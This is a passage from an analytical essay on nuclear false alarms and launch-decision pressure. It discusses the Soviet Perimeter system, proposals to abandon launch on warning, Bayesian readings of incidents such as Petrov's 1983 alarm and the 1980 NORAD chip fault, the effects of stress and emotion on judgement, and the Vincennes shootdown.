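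In an obituary essay published by West Hawaii Today (2012), the journalist David Hoffman recalled that Yarynich had called the secrecy "utter stupidity", because a retaliatory system deters only an adversary who knows about it. The rejected Soviet proposal for an automatic mode was presumably also meant to deter, since leaders would have announced when they activated it. Restraining their own leaders was probably one of several purposes for the Soviet designers, and they may have emphasized it more when they explained the system to Americans decades later.

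Secrecy was also dangerous because, if American intelligence had noticed unusual activity as Soviet leaders activated a launch system it didn't know about, analysts could have taken it for preparation for an attack. Explaining the system beforehand might not have helped much. Podvig points out that there was considerable scepticism in the United States about the Soviet Union's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

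### The officer and the bolder leader

"We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military," Yarynich told Thompson. But if the leaders die, the responsibility passes to the officer in the bunker, who then faces the pressure that the arrangement spared them. For the officer, p is high because the sensors have registered explosions. But s may be low, since more warheads may be on their way to the surviving missiles and there may be no further backup if the bunker is destroyed. Together, these make an immediate launch look best.

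The exchange still has an advantage, because far fewer false alarms will reach the officer than reach the leaders. Leaders may have to decide every time a serious alarm reaches them, while the officer has to decide only if the sensors and the link check both point to an attack. Whether this advantage justifies leaving the final decision to an officer who may be junior depends on how reliably the system filters out false alarms.

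Leaders who feel secure may also take more risks. They might hold out longer in a confrontation or put forces on alert more readily, and each extra week of crisis brings another chance of a grave false alarm. On the earlier figures, a backup that never misfired would cut the risk per alarm from 1% to 0.1%, so leaders would have to cause ten times as many alarms to cancel the benefit. If it misfired in 0.5% of activations, the risk per alarm would be about 0.6%, and two thirds more alarms would cancel the benefit. There is no direct evidence that Perimeter made Soviet leaders bolder, and few of them may have known enough about it to change their behaviour.

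### Protecting the weapons and the order

Leaders can gain time without automating any part of the launch sequence. In the formula, s depends on whether enough weapons survive and whether someone can still order their use. Perimeter improved the chance that an order would get through but did not protect the combat missiles. If the chance that enough missiles survive is 0.6, no communication system can raise s above 0.6.

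Submarines protect the weapons better, because an attacker can't easily find them, but their crews still need an order to fire. Blair reported in 1993 that Russia was building deep command posts in the Urals with hardened antennas, so that commanders could order a strike by submerged submarines. Yarynich had worked on a similar problem in November 1983. According to Hoffman, he spent ten days in a tunnel inside a mountain in the Urals, trying to send a radio signal through the rock. He succeeded, so rocket commanders could direct a war from inside. A protected post like this keeps the decision with senior officers, if they can get there in time.

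McNamara preferred protecting the missiles to launching them on warning. In 1962 he ruled against deploying an early-warning satellite system, partly because hardened silos had made early warning less important. A witness quoted by the National Security Archive remembered him telling an Air Force general that the United States would never launch on warning, even if it needed 10,000 Minuteman missiles to be sure that enough survived. Building that many would have reduced the pressure on a president, but it would have been hugely expensive, and the Soviet Union would have faced thousands more missiles.

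### An order that the president can recall

More recently, *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision* (Winnefeld, 2019) argued that a president should have an alternative to launching immediately or doing nothing. James Winnefeld is a retired admiral who had commanded NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, and served as vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Under his option, "decide under attack", the president orders a response that begins a few hours later. Submarines, bombers that took off at the first warning and any surviving land-based missiles would carry it out. The president cancels the order before the response begins if the alarm proves false, but the forces still carry it out if the attack is real and kills the president.

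| | Immediate launch | No launch | Delayed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attack is real | Retaliation | No retaliation if the president or the command system is lost | Retaliation, which a surviving president can modify |
| The alarm is false | A mistaken nuclear strike | A close call | The president cancels the order |

Winnefeld's main reason is that presidents are likely to be uncertain in the few minutes available, a judgement he bases on the many exercises he has observed. The president could still launch immediately if the evidence left no doubt. Winnefeld also considers the objection that bombers already provide a response that a president can recall. He replies that bombers carry only a small part of the American arsenal and are rarely on alert, and that neither their survival nor their communications are guaranteed.

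Winnefeld accepts that the option is not foolproof. A disaster would require a false warning, a presidential order and then either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or an incapacitated president with no successor at hand. He considers this combination extremely unlikely, and it would be if the events were independent. But he also mentions that a cyberattack could produce a false warning, and an attacker able to do that might also disrupt the communications needed to cancel the order.

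A delayed order also makes it tempting to act on weak evidence. Suppose it raises the chance of retaliation from 0.5 to 0.95, and one mistaken order in 1,000 could not be cancelled. With C = 10V, giving the order would look better than waiting whenever the chance of a real attack exceeded about 2%. If one cancellation in 100 failed, the threshold would be about 18%. A president could therefore have reason to order a nuclear strike in response to an alarm that was probably false, relying on being able to cancel it.

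As Winnefeld says, his option differs from Dead Hand because the president makes the decision, with nothing automatic about it. People would also carry out the order. But in both arrangements, leaders approve retaliation before they know whether an attack is real, and losing contact with them makes a launch more likely. The bunker crew in Perimeter had some evidence of nuclear explosions before it received authority to launch. Winnefeld does not say whether submarine and bomber crews would need such evidence before carrying out an order that nobody had cancelled. Requiring it would protect against a false alarm followed by a communications failure.

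He also wants the United States to publicise the option, so that an enemy would know that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. The Soviet military did not publicise Perimeter, so it never had that advantage.

### Giving up launch on warning

The simplest way to remove the pressure is to give up the option of launching on warning, which creates the deadline. American officials have argued about this since the first early-warning radars. Around 1960, planners at the National Security Council doubted that the new radars would be reliable enough, and they considered it essential that a false warning not trigger the launch of missiles that could not be recalled. They noted that only the Bomb Alarm System, then being deployed, could give definitive information about nuclear detonations. American planners had thus reached the fourth premise of the Soviet argument about 25 years before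 Thompson's date for Perimeter.

Supporters of launch on warning argued mainly that it would deter a real attack, while critics worried about what would happen after a false warning. Harold Brown, later President Carter's secretary of defense, argued in 1970 that the possibility of a prompt launch made an attack on the Minuteman fields "a relatively risky and unattractive" proposition. An enemy who expects to hit empty silos has less reason to strike. Richard Garwin, a physicist who advised the government, also thought that launch on warning strengthened deterrence.

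Some critics also doubted the military value of a quick launch. William Odom, an officer on Carter's White House staff, wrote in 1979 that warning systems were "just not good enough" to establish that American missiles were under attack. Even if the warning was correct, he argued, the missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty, and their explosions could destroy the warheads of any later American strike. If Odom was right about the targets, a president would lose less by waiting than it seemed, and V would be smaller. Paul Nitze, a veteran official known for his hard line on the Soviet Union, thought that launching on warning would be "inexcusably dangerous" during an intense crisis.

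The Reagan administration chose an ambiguous policy. Its 1981 directive required the United States not to rely on launch on warning in an "irrevocable manner", but to leave Soviet planners unsure how it would respond. This preserves some of the deterrent effect that Brown wanted, but does little to reduce the pressure on a president during an alarm, who still has the option to launch and only minutes to use it.

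George W. Bush, as a candidate, warned about the risks of keeping so many weapons on high alert, and Barack Obama called for a smaller role for launch under attack, but neither changed the posture as president. The Carnegie Endowment's *How to Avert a Nuclear War* (2015) described launch on warning as the riskiest scenario and added that cyberwarfare had increased the potential for false alerts. In *Stabilizing Decisions* (2015), Vladimir Dvorkin, a former official in the Strategic Rocket Forces, urged the American and Russian presidents to jointly abandon launch on warning and stop rehearsing it in exercises.

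A joint promise would be hard to verify, because the same radars and missiles can support a prompt launch or a delayed one. The absence of exercises would be easier to observe. Blair wanted to go further by taking all nuclear forces off alert and separating the warheads from their delivery systems, so that nobody could launch within minutes. But during a crisis, either side could start putting the warheads back, and the other might then feel pressure to finish first.

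Yarynich, who had helped to build Perimeter, the Soviet system meant to relieve decision pressure, also came to favour taking missiles off launch-ready alert. He still considered Perimeter useful in 2009. The two positions are compatible because a backup can make leaders more willing to wait, while missiles that need hours of preparation force them to.

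## What an alarm tells a person with incomplete information

To apply the launch threshold, a leader has to estimate p, the chance that an alarm is real. The sensors alone can't supply that figure, because it depends on how likely an attack was beforehand as well as how often the sensors go wrong. The same alarm may be almost certainly false on one day and as likely true as false on another.

### The same alarm in peacetime and in a crisis

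Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how these things combine. Let π be the prior, meaning the chance of an attack on a given day before any alarm sounds. Let d be the chance that the sensors detect a real attack, and f the chance that they produce a false alarm on a day without one. Then

P(attack | alarm) = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

Suppose that the sensors detect 95% of attacks and produce a false alarm this serious on 1 day in 1,000. If the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in a million, as it might be in quiet times, an alarm has only about a 0.1% chance of being real, because a million such days would produce roughly 1,000 false alarms and one attack. If the daily chance is 1 in 1,000, as it might be in a severe crisis, the same alarm has about a 49% chance of being real, because real and false alarms are then almost equally common.

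An alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by d/f, which is 950 here. An alarm from a second sensor with the same error rates multiplies them by 950 again, but only if the two sensors' errors are independent. If the fault that triggers the first sensor has a 50% chance of also triggering the second, the second alarm less than doubles the odds.

| Evidence | Prior of 1 in a million | Prior of 1 in 1,000 |
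|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 0.1% | 49% |
| Two alarms from independent sensors | 47% | 99.9% |
| Two alarms from sensors that share half their false alarms | 0.2% | 64% |
| One alarm, while an independent sensor stays silent | 0.005% | 4.5% |

For a leader who considers a mistaken launch ten times as bad as a failure to retaliate, 99.9% is above every launch threshold calculated earlier, and 64% is below all of them. Whether a launch looks justified can therefore depend on whether two sensors share a fault, which a duty officer may be unable to check in the time available.

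Nobody knows the true prior probability of an attack. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* cautions that such figures may be "fuzzy" because there is so little evidence to base them on. False alarms are easier to count, though the count depends on what qualifies. *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a US naval officer's thesis (Marsh, 1985), counts six at NORAD from 1978 to 1980. The Harvard Crimson's *How likely is accidental nuclear war* reports that between January 1979 and June 1980 American duty officers held 3,703 routine conference calls, another 148 because the displays seemed to indicate a possible attack, and five threat assessment conferences, which involved more senior commanders. Counting those five as false alarms gives a rate of about one every 109 days. If that rate replaced 1 day in 1,000, an alarm during the crisis would mean a 9% chance of attack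 instead of 49%.

Some of these calls concerned real missiles. In March 1980, sensors detected two Soviet launches from the Kuril Islands area, and one missile's possible path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reports that the conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that both missiles had landed in Kamchatka. The sensors had worked correctly, and a second sensor would have confirmed the launches. Independent sensors protect against faults, but they can't show the purpose of a real launch.

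An assessment can also give a crisis too much weight. According to Blair, NORAD in effect weighted satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence equally, and positive indications from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Political tension and one false alarm could therefore produce a high-confidence assessment that an attack was under way. On the figures above, that combination should leave an officer undecided, with the probability of an attack at 49%.

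### Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren sounded at Serpukhov-15, the Soviet early-warning satellite command centre south of Moscow. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more, and changed its message from "launch" to "missile strike". Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest".

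Sunlight reflected off high clouds probably caused the alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres up, and in line with the sun and the missile field at Malmstrom in Montana. Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the autumn equinox, high clouds at that angle could reflect sunlight into the infrared sensor, producing a flash that resembled a rocket plume. As more clouds caught the light, the computer registered more launches. This is a reconstruction, but it fits the reported finding of the Soviet investigation that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting conditions.

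The five reported launches were therefore much weaker evidence than they seemed. All five reports came from one satellite, under the same lighting conditions, through the same program. Petrov, who found the result suspicious because it was so clear, said that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the system confirmed it. But if every check processed the same misleading signal, passing all of them added little evidence.

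Petrov had two other sources of information. One was the operators at the centre, who could watch the picture from the satellite's sensors directly and saw no missiles. This check was independent of the program that had raised the alarm, though not of the satellite. How much it influenced Petrov is uncertain, because his accounts vary. The PIR Center's *The feat of lieutenant colonel Petrov* (2020), a sceptical Russian essay, points out that in some interviews he said the rules forbade him to use the operators' information, and in others that it had helped him decide.

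The rest of Petrov's evidence came from his general knowledge. He thought a surprise attack unlikely, even in a tense year. He knew that the satellite system was new and that false alarms happened. He believed that the United States would start a nuclear war with a massive strike, not five missiles. Bayes' rule shows how strong that last clue could be. Suppose that only 1 in 100 real attacks would begin with so few missiles, but 90 in 100 false alarms would show so few. Someone who had put the chance of an attack at 49% should then lower it to about 1%.

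However, the clue was reliable only if Petrov was right about American plans. Soviet planners also feared a decapitating strike, which might begin with a few missiles aimed at Moscow, and an officer who applied Petrov's reasoning to such an attack would have dismissed it. Petrov told the BBC that he was never absolutely sure and that the odds had been 50-50, but he had telephoned army headquarters and said firmly that the system had malfunctioned.

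### Whether he prevented a war

In the popular version of the story, Petrov broke his instructions by keeping the alarm from his superiors, who would otherwise have retaliated. The BBC told it this way, and academic work still repeats it. For example, *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) says that he decided not to report the warning and that a report could have led the Soviet leadership to order immediate retaliation.

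Podvig disputes most of this. The computer appears to have sent the alarm automatically up the whole chain of command to the General Staff, so Petrov could not withhold it, but he added his assessment that it was false. Forden and colleagues likewise infer from Petrov's account that the General Staff was telephoning him to ask for more information. The command posts of the early-warning army and the Air Defence Forces stood between Serpukhov-15 and the General Staff, and Podvig considers it likely that someone there would have recognised the error without Petrov. Alarms reached the General Staff with some regularity, so its officers had seen earlier ones that no attack followed. If everyone had failed to recognise the error, the most the leaders could have done under the Soviet procedure was issue the preliminary command and wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

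Blair was less confident. He thought that Soviet leaders, told that an attack was under way and given a couple of minutes to decide, would have retaliated. Podvig's argument is better supported because it rests on how the launch procedure worked, while Blair was judging how frightened people would behave. But the system did technically allow a launch on sensor data alone. Podvig also infers what the higher command posts would have done from a lack of evidence that they believed the alarm, when very little documentary evidence about Soviet accidents exists.

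The PIR Center goes further and calls the night routine. It quotes a retired general, Vasily Lata, who said the satellites were still in trial operation and not yet connected to the launch procedure. That is hard to reconcile with Podvig's account, in which the military formally accepted the system in December 1982 and, after the alarm, set up a high-level commission that reported to the minister of defence. The alarm was serious by Soviet standards, though a launch was probably still several steps away.

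The Soviet Union apparently responded by adding a more independent second view. According to Forden and colleagues, from the following year it kept a backup satellite in geostationary orbit over the eastern Atlantic. The satellites watched the American missile fields from very different angles, so at least one would always have a view free of reflections.

### June 1980 and the missiles that had already landed

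American officers had faced a similar problem three years earlier, with better information but a more unusual fault. NORAD received data from all the warning satellites and radars and sent its analysis to three other command centres: Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the Pentagon and an alternate centre in Maryland. These centres also received data directly from some of the sensors. In *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, Podvig (2023) reconstructed the night of 3 June from declassified records, which disagree on several details.

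| Time (US Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:25 am | Strategic Air Command's display shows two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, 200 |
| 2:27 | Strategic Air Command sends bomber and tanker crews to their aircraft to start engines |
| 2:28 | NORAD reports that no sensor has detected anything |
| 2:31 | Strategic Air Command's display shows 2,020 intercontinental missiles |
| 2:37 | The Pentagon's display shows 200 missiles |
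| 2:39 | The Pentagon's duty officer convenes a routine conference |
| 2:49 | The duty officer raises it to a threat assessment conference |
| 2:51 | Pacific Command's airborne command post takes off |
| 2:57 | The conference ends, and Strategic Air Command ends its alert a minute later |

*False Missile Alert* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum from Harold Brown to President Carter, reports that at one point a display showed 220 intercontinental missiles, all as having already hit the United States. NORAD's own screen never showed any of them because its data arrived by a different route.

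Investigators traced the error to a minicomputer that passed NORAD's data to the other centres. NORAD continuously sent them a missile count to test the lines, even when there was nothing to report. The count should have been a row of zeros, but a faulty 46-cent chip apparently replaced some of them with 2s. This explains the 2, the 200 and the 2,020, though Podvig notes that it doesn't quite explain a brief display of 9,000 missiles on 28 May. The diagnosis was never entirely certain, because NORAD couldn't make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Brown wrote to Carter about this in July, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

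On 6 June the fault recurred, despite a software change meant to catch it. Bomber crews started their engines again, but this time NORAD immediately said it had no confidence in the displays, and the conference ended within minutes.

Brown (1980), in *False Missile Alerts*, told Carter that short missile flight times made a "semi automated" warning system necessary. He wrote that such a system would sometimes mislead, but that "human safeguards" would catch every false alarm. In June 1980 they did, because officers could see that the satellites and radars had detected nothing. By Bayes' rule, the lack of detections from these independent sensors made a real attack less probable. Brown claimed that the appropriate people had recognised the error within two or three minutes.

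Podvig is less impressed. If everyone knew by 2:28 or soon after that the data were false, he sees no good reason to convene a conference 11 minutes later, let alone raise it to a higher level. Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater, who investigated, accepted that the duty officer had raised it to make sure everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig finds this explanation too generous and suspects the officers were working through their checklists, none of which allowed them simply to conclude that they did not trust the display.

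Starting the bombers' engines was easier to defend. Strategic Air Command kept its bombers on the ground and had to get them away before missiles arrived, so it raised their readiness on any warning, however doubtful. Since crews can shut engines down again, this makes sense even when an attack is very unlikely. But one side may see the other's precaution as a threat. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet duty officers might detect an American alert and respond with their own, starting a chain reaction. An official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as the American ones.

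Brown also had the opposite worry, and told Carter he was determined not to let repeated false alarms "cause a real alarm to be ignored". As f rises, each alarm is weaker evidence of an attack, and officers are right to trust it less. An unreliable warning system is therefore dangerous because people may believe a false alarm or dismiss a true one.

### An alert order that almost nobody obeyed

In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent the command centres of the Soviet Strategic Rocket Forces an automatically generated order to go on combat alert. Podvig, drawing on a book by Yarynich, reports that the order reached about thirty centres, from the central command post down to the missile divisions. Only one, at division level, put its unit on alert. The others concluded that the order was a mistake.

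The order raised readiness and could not launch anything, so this was a mild incident. It is still striking that almost every command centre ignored it, because the officers had been trained to carry out orders promptly. Podvig does not explain how these centres recognised the mistake. They may have noticed that there was no crisis to justify an alert, or telephoned one another. Either would have given them information that was not in the order. The same reaction to a genuine order would be less reassuring, because it would leave most of the force unprepared for war.

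### VRYAN and the estimate before the alarm

In the Soviet Union, the prior expectation of an attack came partly from a computer program. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence and security service, ran the program, called VRYAN after the Russian acronym for a surprise nuclear missile attack. A 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel that advises the US president, described it as a model meant to "objectively measure" the balance of power between the two sides. It would give a warning when the Soviet Union had become so weak relative to the United States that a pre-emptive Soviet attack might be justified. Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program* quotes the board's finding that the database held more than 40,000 weighted elements and that Soviet officials were "highly dependent" on the model during the war scare of the early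 1980s.

The output depended on the data KGB officers supplied. Schwartz and Horowitz, citing the board's report, write that these data were selective and tended to confirm what Soviet officials already believed about American aggressiveness. The CIA (1997) found that the KGB had abandoned caution and proper tradecraft in collecting warning intelligence for RYAN, the wider operation to detect preparations for an attack. The KGB also relied heavily on East German intelligence.

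A larger database would not have helped, as a simple example shows. Suppose officers abroad make 1,000 observations, of which 100 look hostile and 900 harmless. If they forward every hostile one but only one in nine of the harmless ones, half of the entries in the database will be hostile. Even if a program weights those entries carefully, its estimate can greatly overstate the threat, because the database is missing the other 800 harmless observations.

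As far as is known, VRYAN did not process satellite alarms. But anyone who accepted its assessment would have started with a higher prior probability of attack when an alarm came. With a crisis prior instead of a peacetime one, they would have judged the same alarm from the same sensors about as likely to be true as false.

Accounts differ on how far Soviet leaders believed that an attack was coming. According to the National Security Archive, a CIA analysis from December 1983 concluded that Moscow was playing up the danger of war and did not expect a confrontation soon. The advisory board later judged that the fear had been genuine. Schwartz and Horowitz say that VRYAN's bias contributed to the raised readiness of Soviet nuclear forces during Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983. The Soviet military put air forces in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert, but it is hard to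 separate the program's influence from that of the people who had chosen its data, who would have been suspicious of the United States even without a computer.

### What people knew that the sensors could not register

In most of these incidents, people recognised the error because they could compare the alarm with something other than the device that raised it. The American officers had separate sensors, and Petrov had an idea of how a war would begin. Soviet operators also knew that their equipment was unreliable. Podvig gives much weight to a general expectation that nuclear war would follow a long crisis or a conventional conflict, which made it easier to dismiss an alarm that came without either.

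Engineers could program some of this knowledge into a machine. A rule that ignored attacks of fewer than ten missiles would have rejected the 1983 alarm, but it would have accepted the June 1980 alarm of 2,020 missiles, and an enemy who learned of the rule could attack with nine. It would also have failed on 9 November 1979, when software that simulated a Soviet attack fed its data into NORAD's live warning displays. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that operators saw what looked unmistakably like an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and missiles.

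That night Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was told by telephone that 250 missiles were on their way, and then that there were 2,200. According to Robert Gates, who had worked on his staff, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when he heard that other warning systems had detected no launches. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that almost from the start they had thought the alarm was very probably false. But a later posting by the National Security Archive reports that NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an attack was under way. If so, the people at the centre of the warning system were wrong for a time, and corrected their mistake using data from the other sensors.

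Sometimes somebody had the decisive fact but had not passed it on. In January 1978, the commander of a Soviet radar site in the Far East ran the combat computer in training mode while showing the equipment to a visiting party official, and did not tell headquarters. A warning of the simulated attack from China reached the General Staff, and the early-warning army cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the projected impact.

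In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a large research rocket that scientists had launched from Norway. Norway had announced its launches in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar operators. A better sensor or program would not have prevented the alarm, because the operators needed a message that another person could have sent them. Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with military leaders. Podvig doubts this, because no knowledgeable and disinterested source has confirmed it and there are signs that officials only demonstrated the briefcase to him the day after the launch.

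### Why averted disasters give no success rate

Nobody has launched a nuclear weapon because of a false alarm, but this does not necessarily show that human judgement worked well in each incident. Brown came close to suggesting that it did in June 1980, when he wrote that there was "no chance" of irretrievable action on ambiguous computer data.

The number of failures is certainly zero, because an accidental nuclear launch could hardly have stayed secret. But zero failures in a few trials proves little. If ten grave alarms all ended safely, the chance of disaster per alarm could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level. The record is also subject to survivorship bias, the error of judging a risk only from cases that came through it. If one of these alarms had led to a full-scale war, there might be nobody left to compile the list. Even with a 10% chance of disaster each time, ten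 alarms would all pass safely about 35% of the time, and historians would then find a perfect record despite the high risk.

The number of trials is uncertain too. Before June 1980, NORAD did not record false messages caused by its own computers and communication equipment, although it told the senators that such messages occurred two or three times a year. The Soviet record is fragmentary, and some American material remains secret. In January 2025, the US government declassified *False Missile Alerts* (1980), a Department of Defense memorandum on the June incidents, but withheld the warning procedures.

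Even in well-documented cases, it is hard to tell what human judgement contributed. If Podvig is right about 1983, the Soviet launch procedure would have prevented a war whatever Petrov had reported. Conditions were also fairly favourable, because none of the alarms described here came at the height of a direct military confrontation between the superpowers, when the prior probability of an attack would have been highest and a correct judgement hardest. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford who studied the American incidents, argued that officers might have reacted more dangerously if a false alarm had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious political confrontation.

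All of the alarms were also false, so an officer who dismissed every one without looking at the screen would have been right each time. The record can't show how often people would fail to recognise a real attack, because there has never been one.

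## How stress, time pressure and emotion affect operators

Petrov and the officers at NORAD were not under attack when they assessed their alarms. In a real crisis, an operator may be under attack, exhausted and afraid, with a minute or two to decide. These conditions usually occur together, and people often call all of them stress. But acute stress, lack of time, and emotions such as fear and anger affect judgement in different ways, so a measure that helps with one may do little for another. For example, more time to decide probably helps a hurried officer more than an angry one.

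### Acute stress

Acute stress is the body's response to an immediate threat. The heart beats faster, adrenaline rises and attention narrows to whatever seems most dangerous. Working memory, the small mental store in which people hold facts while they compare them, becomes less reliable. Narrow attention can help someone dodge a car, but it hinders an officer who has to keep several facts in mind at once to weigh a satellite report against radar that has detected nothing and the political situation.

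Laboratory stress usually has a modest effect. In 2016 the psychologist Grant Shields and colleagues pooled 51 experiments with about 2,500 participants and found that acute stress reduced working memory by about a fifth of a standard deviation. In such experiments, participants typically give a speech before an unfriendly panel or hold a hand in ice water.

Military exercises have produced much larger effects. In *Severe decrements in cognition function and mood induced by sleep loss, heat*, Lieberman, Bathalon and colleagues (2005) followed 31 officers from an elite US Army unit through 53 hours of simulated combat in the heat. The officers slept for three hours in total and lost an average of 4.1 kilograms, mostly water. Computerised tests before, during and after the exercise showed substantial declines in vigilance, reaction time, attention, memory and reasoning. The officers were fit,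 experienced men with an average age of about 31, so neither selection nor training protected them. However, the exercise combined stress with sleep loss, dehydration and hunger, so the study can't separate their effects. A president woken by an aide with a warning would be tired, but not as depleted as these officers.

An experiment at a US military survival school comes closer to isolating fear and confrontation. In 2004 the psychiatrist Charles Morgan, one of Lieberman's co-authors, and other colleagues reported on about 500 service members who had been through a mock prison camp. A day after leaving the camp, the participants tried to identify their interrogator. In a live line-up, about 30% succeeded after a high-stress interrogation, which included physical confrontation, and 62% after a low-stress one, which did not. Both kinds took place in the same camp, so hunger and lack of sleep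 can't easily explain the difference. The test measured memory for a face, not the quality of a decision, but it is a reason to be cautious about relying on what a frightened witness is sure they saw.

### Whether a little stress helps

Many textbooks describe an inverted U, in which performance improves as arousal rises to a moderate level and declines as it rises further. The idea goes back to 1908, when Robert Yerkes and John Dodson trained mice to choose between two boxes and gave them electric shocks for mistakes. On harder versions of the task, the mice learned fastest with medium shocks. On the easiest version, they learned faster with stronger shocks. The experiment tested how punishment affected learning in small groups of mice, and psychologists only later turned the results into a general law of arousal and performance.

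The evidence for that law in people is weak. When Lori Muse and colleagues reviewed 52 studies of stress at work in 2003, far more of them found a steady decline in performance as stress rose than an inverted U. They added that few studies had covered a wide enough range of stress to test the curve fairly. A bored operator probably does perform worse than an alert one. But nobody can use the curve to work out how much stress a launch officer can tolerate, because the best level would depend on the person and the task, and researchers do not agree on how to measure arousal.

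The difference between easy and hard tasks may matter more than the shape of the curve. Moderate stress tends to impair reasoning more than simple, well-practised actions. If this applies to launch crews, stress will impair an officer's judgement of whether an alarm is real before it impairs the ability to turn a key. In severe conditions like those of Lieberman's exercise, even reaction time worsens.

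### Lack of time

Even a calm person can run out of time, and time pressure can change how people make decisions. In 1988 John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson asked people to choose between gambles on a computer that recorded which information they opened. With a limit of 25 seconds, participants mainly worked faster and became somewhat more selective about the information they looked at. With 15 seconds, they also changed their method, comparing the gambles on one feature at a time instead of assessing each gamble as a whole.

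Relying on a single feature can be a sensible way to use 15 seconds, if the person picks the right one. In a warning centre, an officer might check the number of missiles but not whether two sensors share a fault. Breathing exercises and stress training would not fix this. A better display might, because the officer could find the decisive fact faster.

*Psychology and the Fragility of Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), a preprint, combines these influences in a single function. In this function, stress, bias and sensitivity to loss increase a decision-maker's errors, decision time reduces them, and deterrence becomes fragile once errors exceed a critical threshold. This is a useful way to state the problem, but nobody can use it to calculate how many minutes would offset a given amount of stress without measuring the quantities. More time also always reduces errors in the function, although people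 can spend an extra minute looking at the wrong screen.

### Fear and anger

Fear and anger are both unpleasant and both put the body on alert, but they change estimates of risk in opposite directions. About two months after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Jennifer Lerner and colleagues tested a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans. They used news material and writing tasks to make some participants more afraid and others more angry about the attacks. The frightened participants gave higher estimates of future risks and planned more precautions than the angry ones. Lerner's explanation is that frightened people feel uncertain and lacking in control, while angry people feel certain that someone else is to blame.

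In a launch decision, fear could therefore raise a leader's estimate that an alarm is real. Anger could instead make retaliation seem more valuable and a mistake seem less serious. In the earlier calculation, a leader who considers a mistaken launch ten times as bad as a failure to retaliate, and who has an even chance of retaliating after waiting, should launch at once only if the chance of a real attack exceeds 95%. If anger doubled the value that leader placed on retaliation and halved the perceived seriousness of a mistake, the threshold would fall to 83% with no change in the evidence.

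These figures are only an illustration, and Lerner's participants were citizens answering questions, not officials in control of weapons. The effect of fear is also harder to predict than the experiment might suggest. A leader may fear the incoming missiles, the act of launching, or both, and these fears push toward opposite decisions.

### Seven minutes aboard the Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a scheduled passenger flight from Bandar Abbas, Iran, to Dubai with about 290 people on board. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) is unusually good evidence about judgement in combat, because the investigators could compare the crew's memories with data tapes from the ship's computers.

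The Vincennes carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks many aircraft at once and can direct missiles at them. Aegis was operating semiautomatically that day, since the captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire and turned the key himself.

The crew of the USS Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield. Intelligence reports had warned of an operation around the 4 July holiday, and in 1987 an Iraqi aircraft had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, by mistake. At 06:43 UTC, four minutes before the airliner took off, the Vincennes began firing at Iranian gunboats.

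| Time (UTC) | What the ship's system recorded | What the crew did or reported |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | An aircraft 47 nautical miles away, transmitting code 6760 in Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | An operator labels it "unknown–assumed enemy" |
| 06:48 | 2,500 feet at 44 miles | The identification supervisor checks the airline schedule |
| 06:49 | About 4,000 feet at 40 miles | The ship sends its first radio warning |
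| 06:50 | 6,160 feet at 34 miles, still only the Mode III code | The supervisor reports a Mode II military code associated with Iranian F-14s, and an operator tags the aircraft "F-14"; one of the ship's guns jams |
| 06:51 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles | The ship tells its commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; an officer calls out that it may be a commercial aircraft |
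| 06:52 | About 10,000 feet at 20 miles | Rogers holds fire; some of the crew later remember a descent |
| 06:53 | About 11,000 feet at 15 miles, and climbing | Reports of falling altitude begin around the end of this minute, as Rogers decides to fire |
| 06:54 | 12,950 feet at 10 miles, at 385 knots | Two missiles leave the ship; several operators remember an altitude of 7,000 to 8,000 feet |

The missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet, eight miles from the ship. The plane had climbed continuously since take-off and stayed in its air corridor.

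The mistaken report of an F-14 probably began with identification equipment that was awkward to use. The identification supervisor selected the airliner on his console as it left Bandar Abbas and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. Its symbol moved with the aircraft, but the area from which the equipment read codes stayed over the airfield until someone moved it by hand. Atmospheric conditions were carrying radio waves unusually far that morning, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered the ship's signal. The supervisor then attributed the military code to the airliner.

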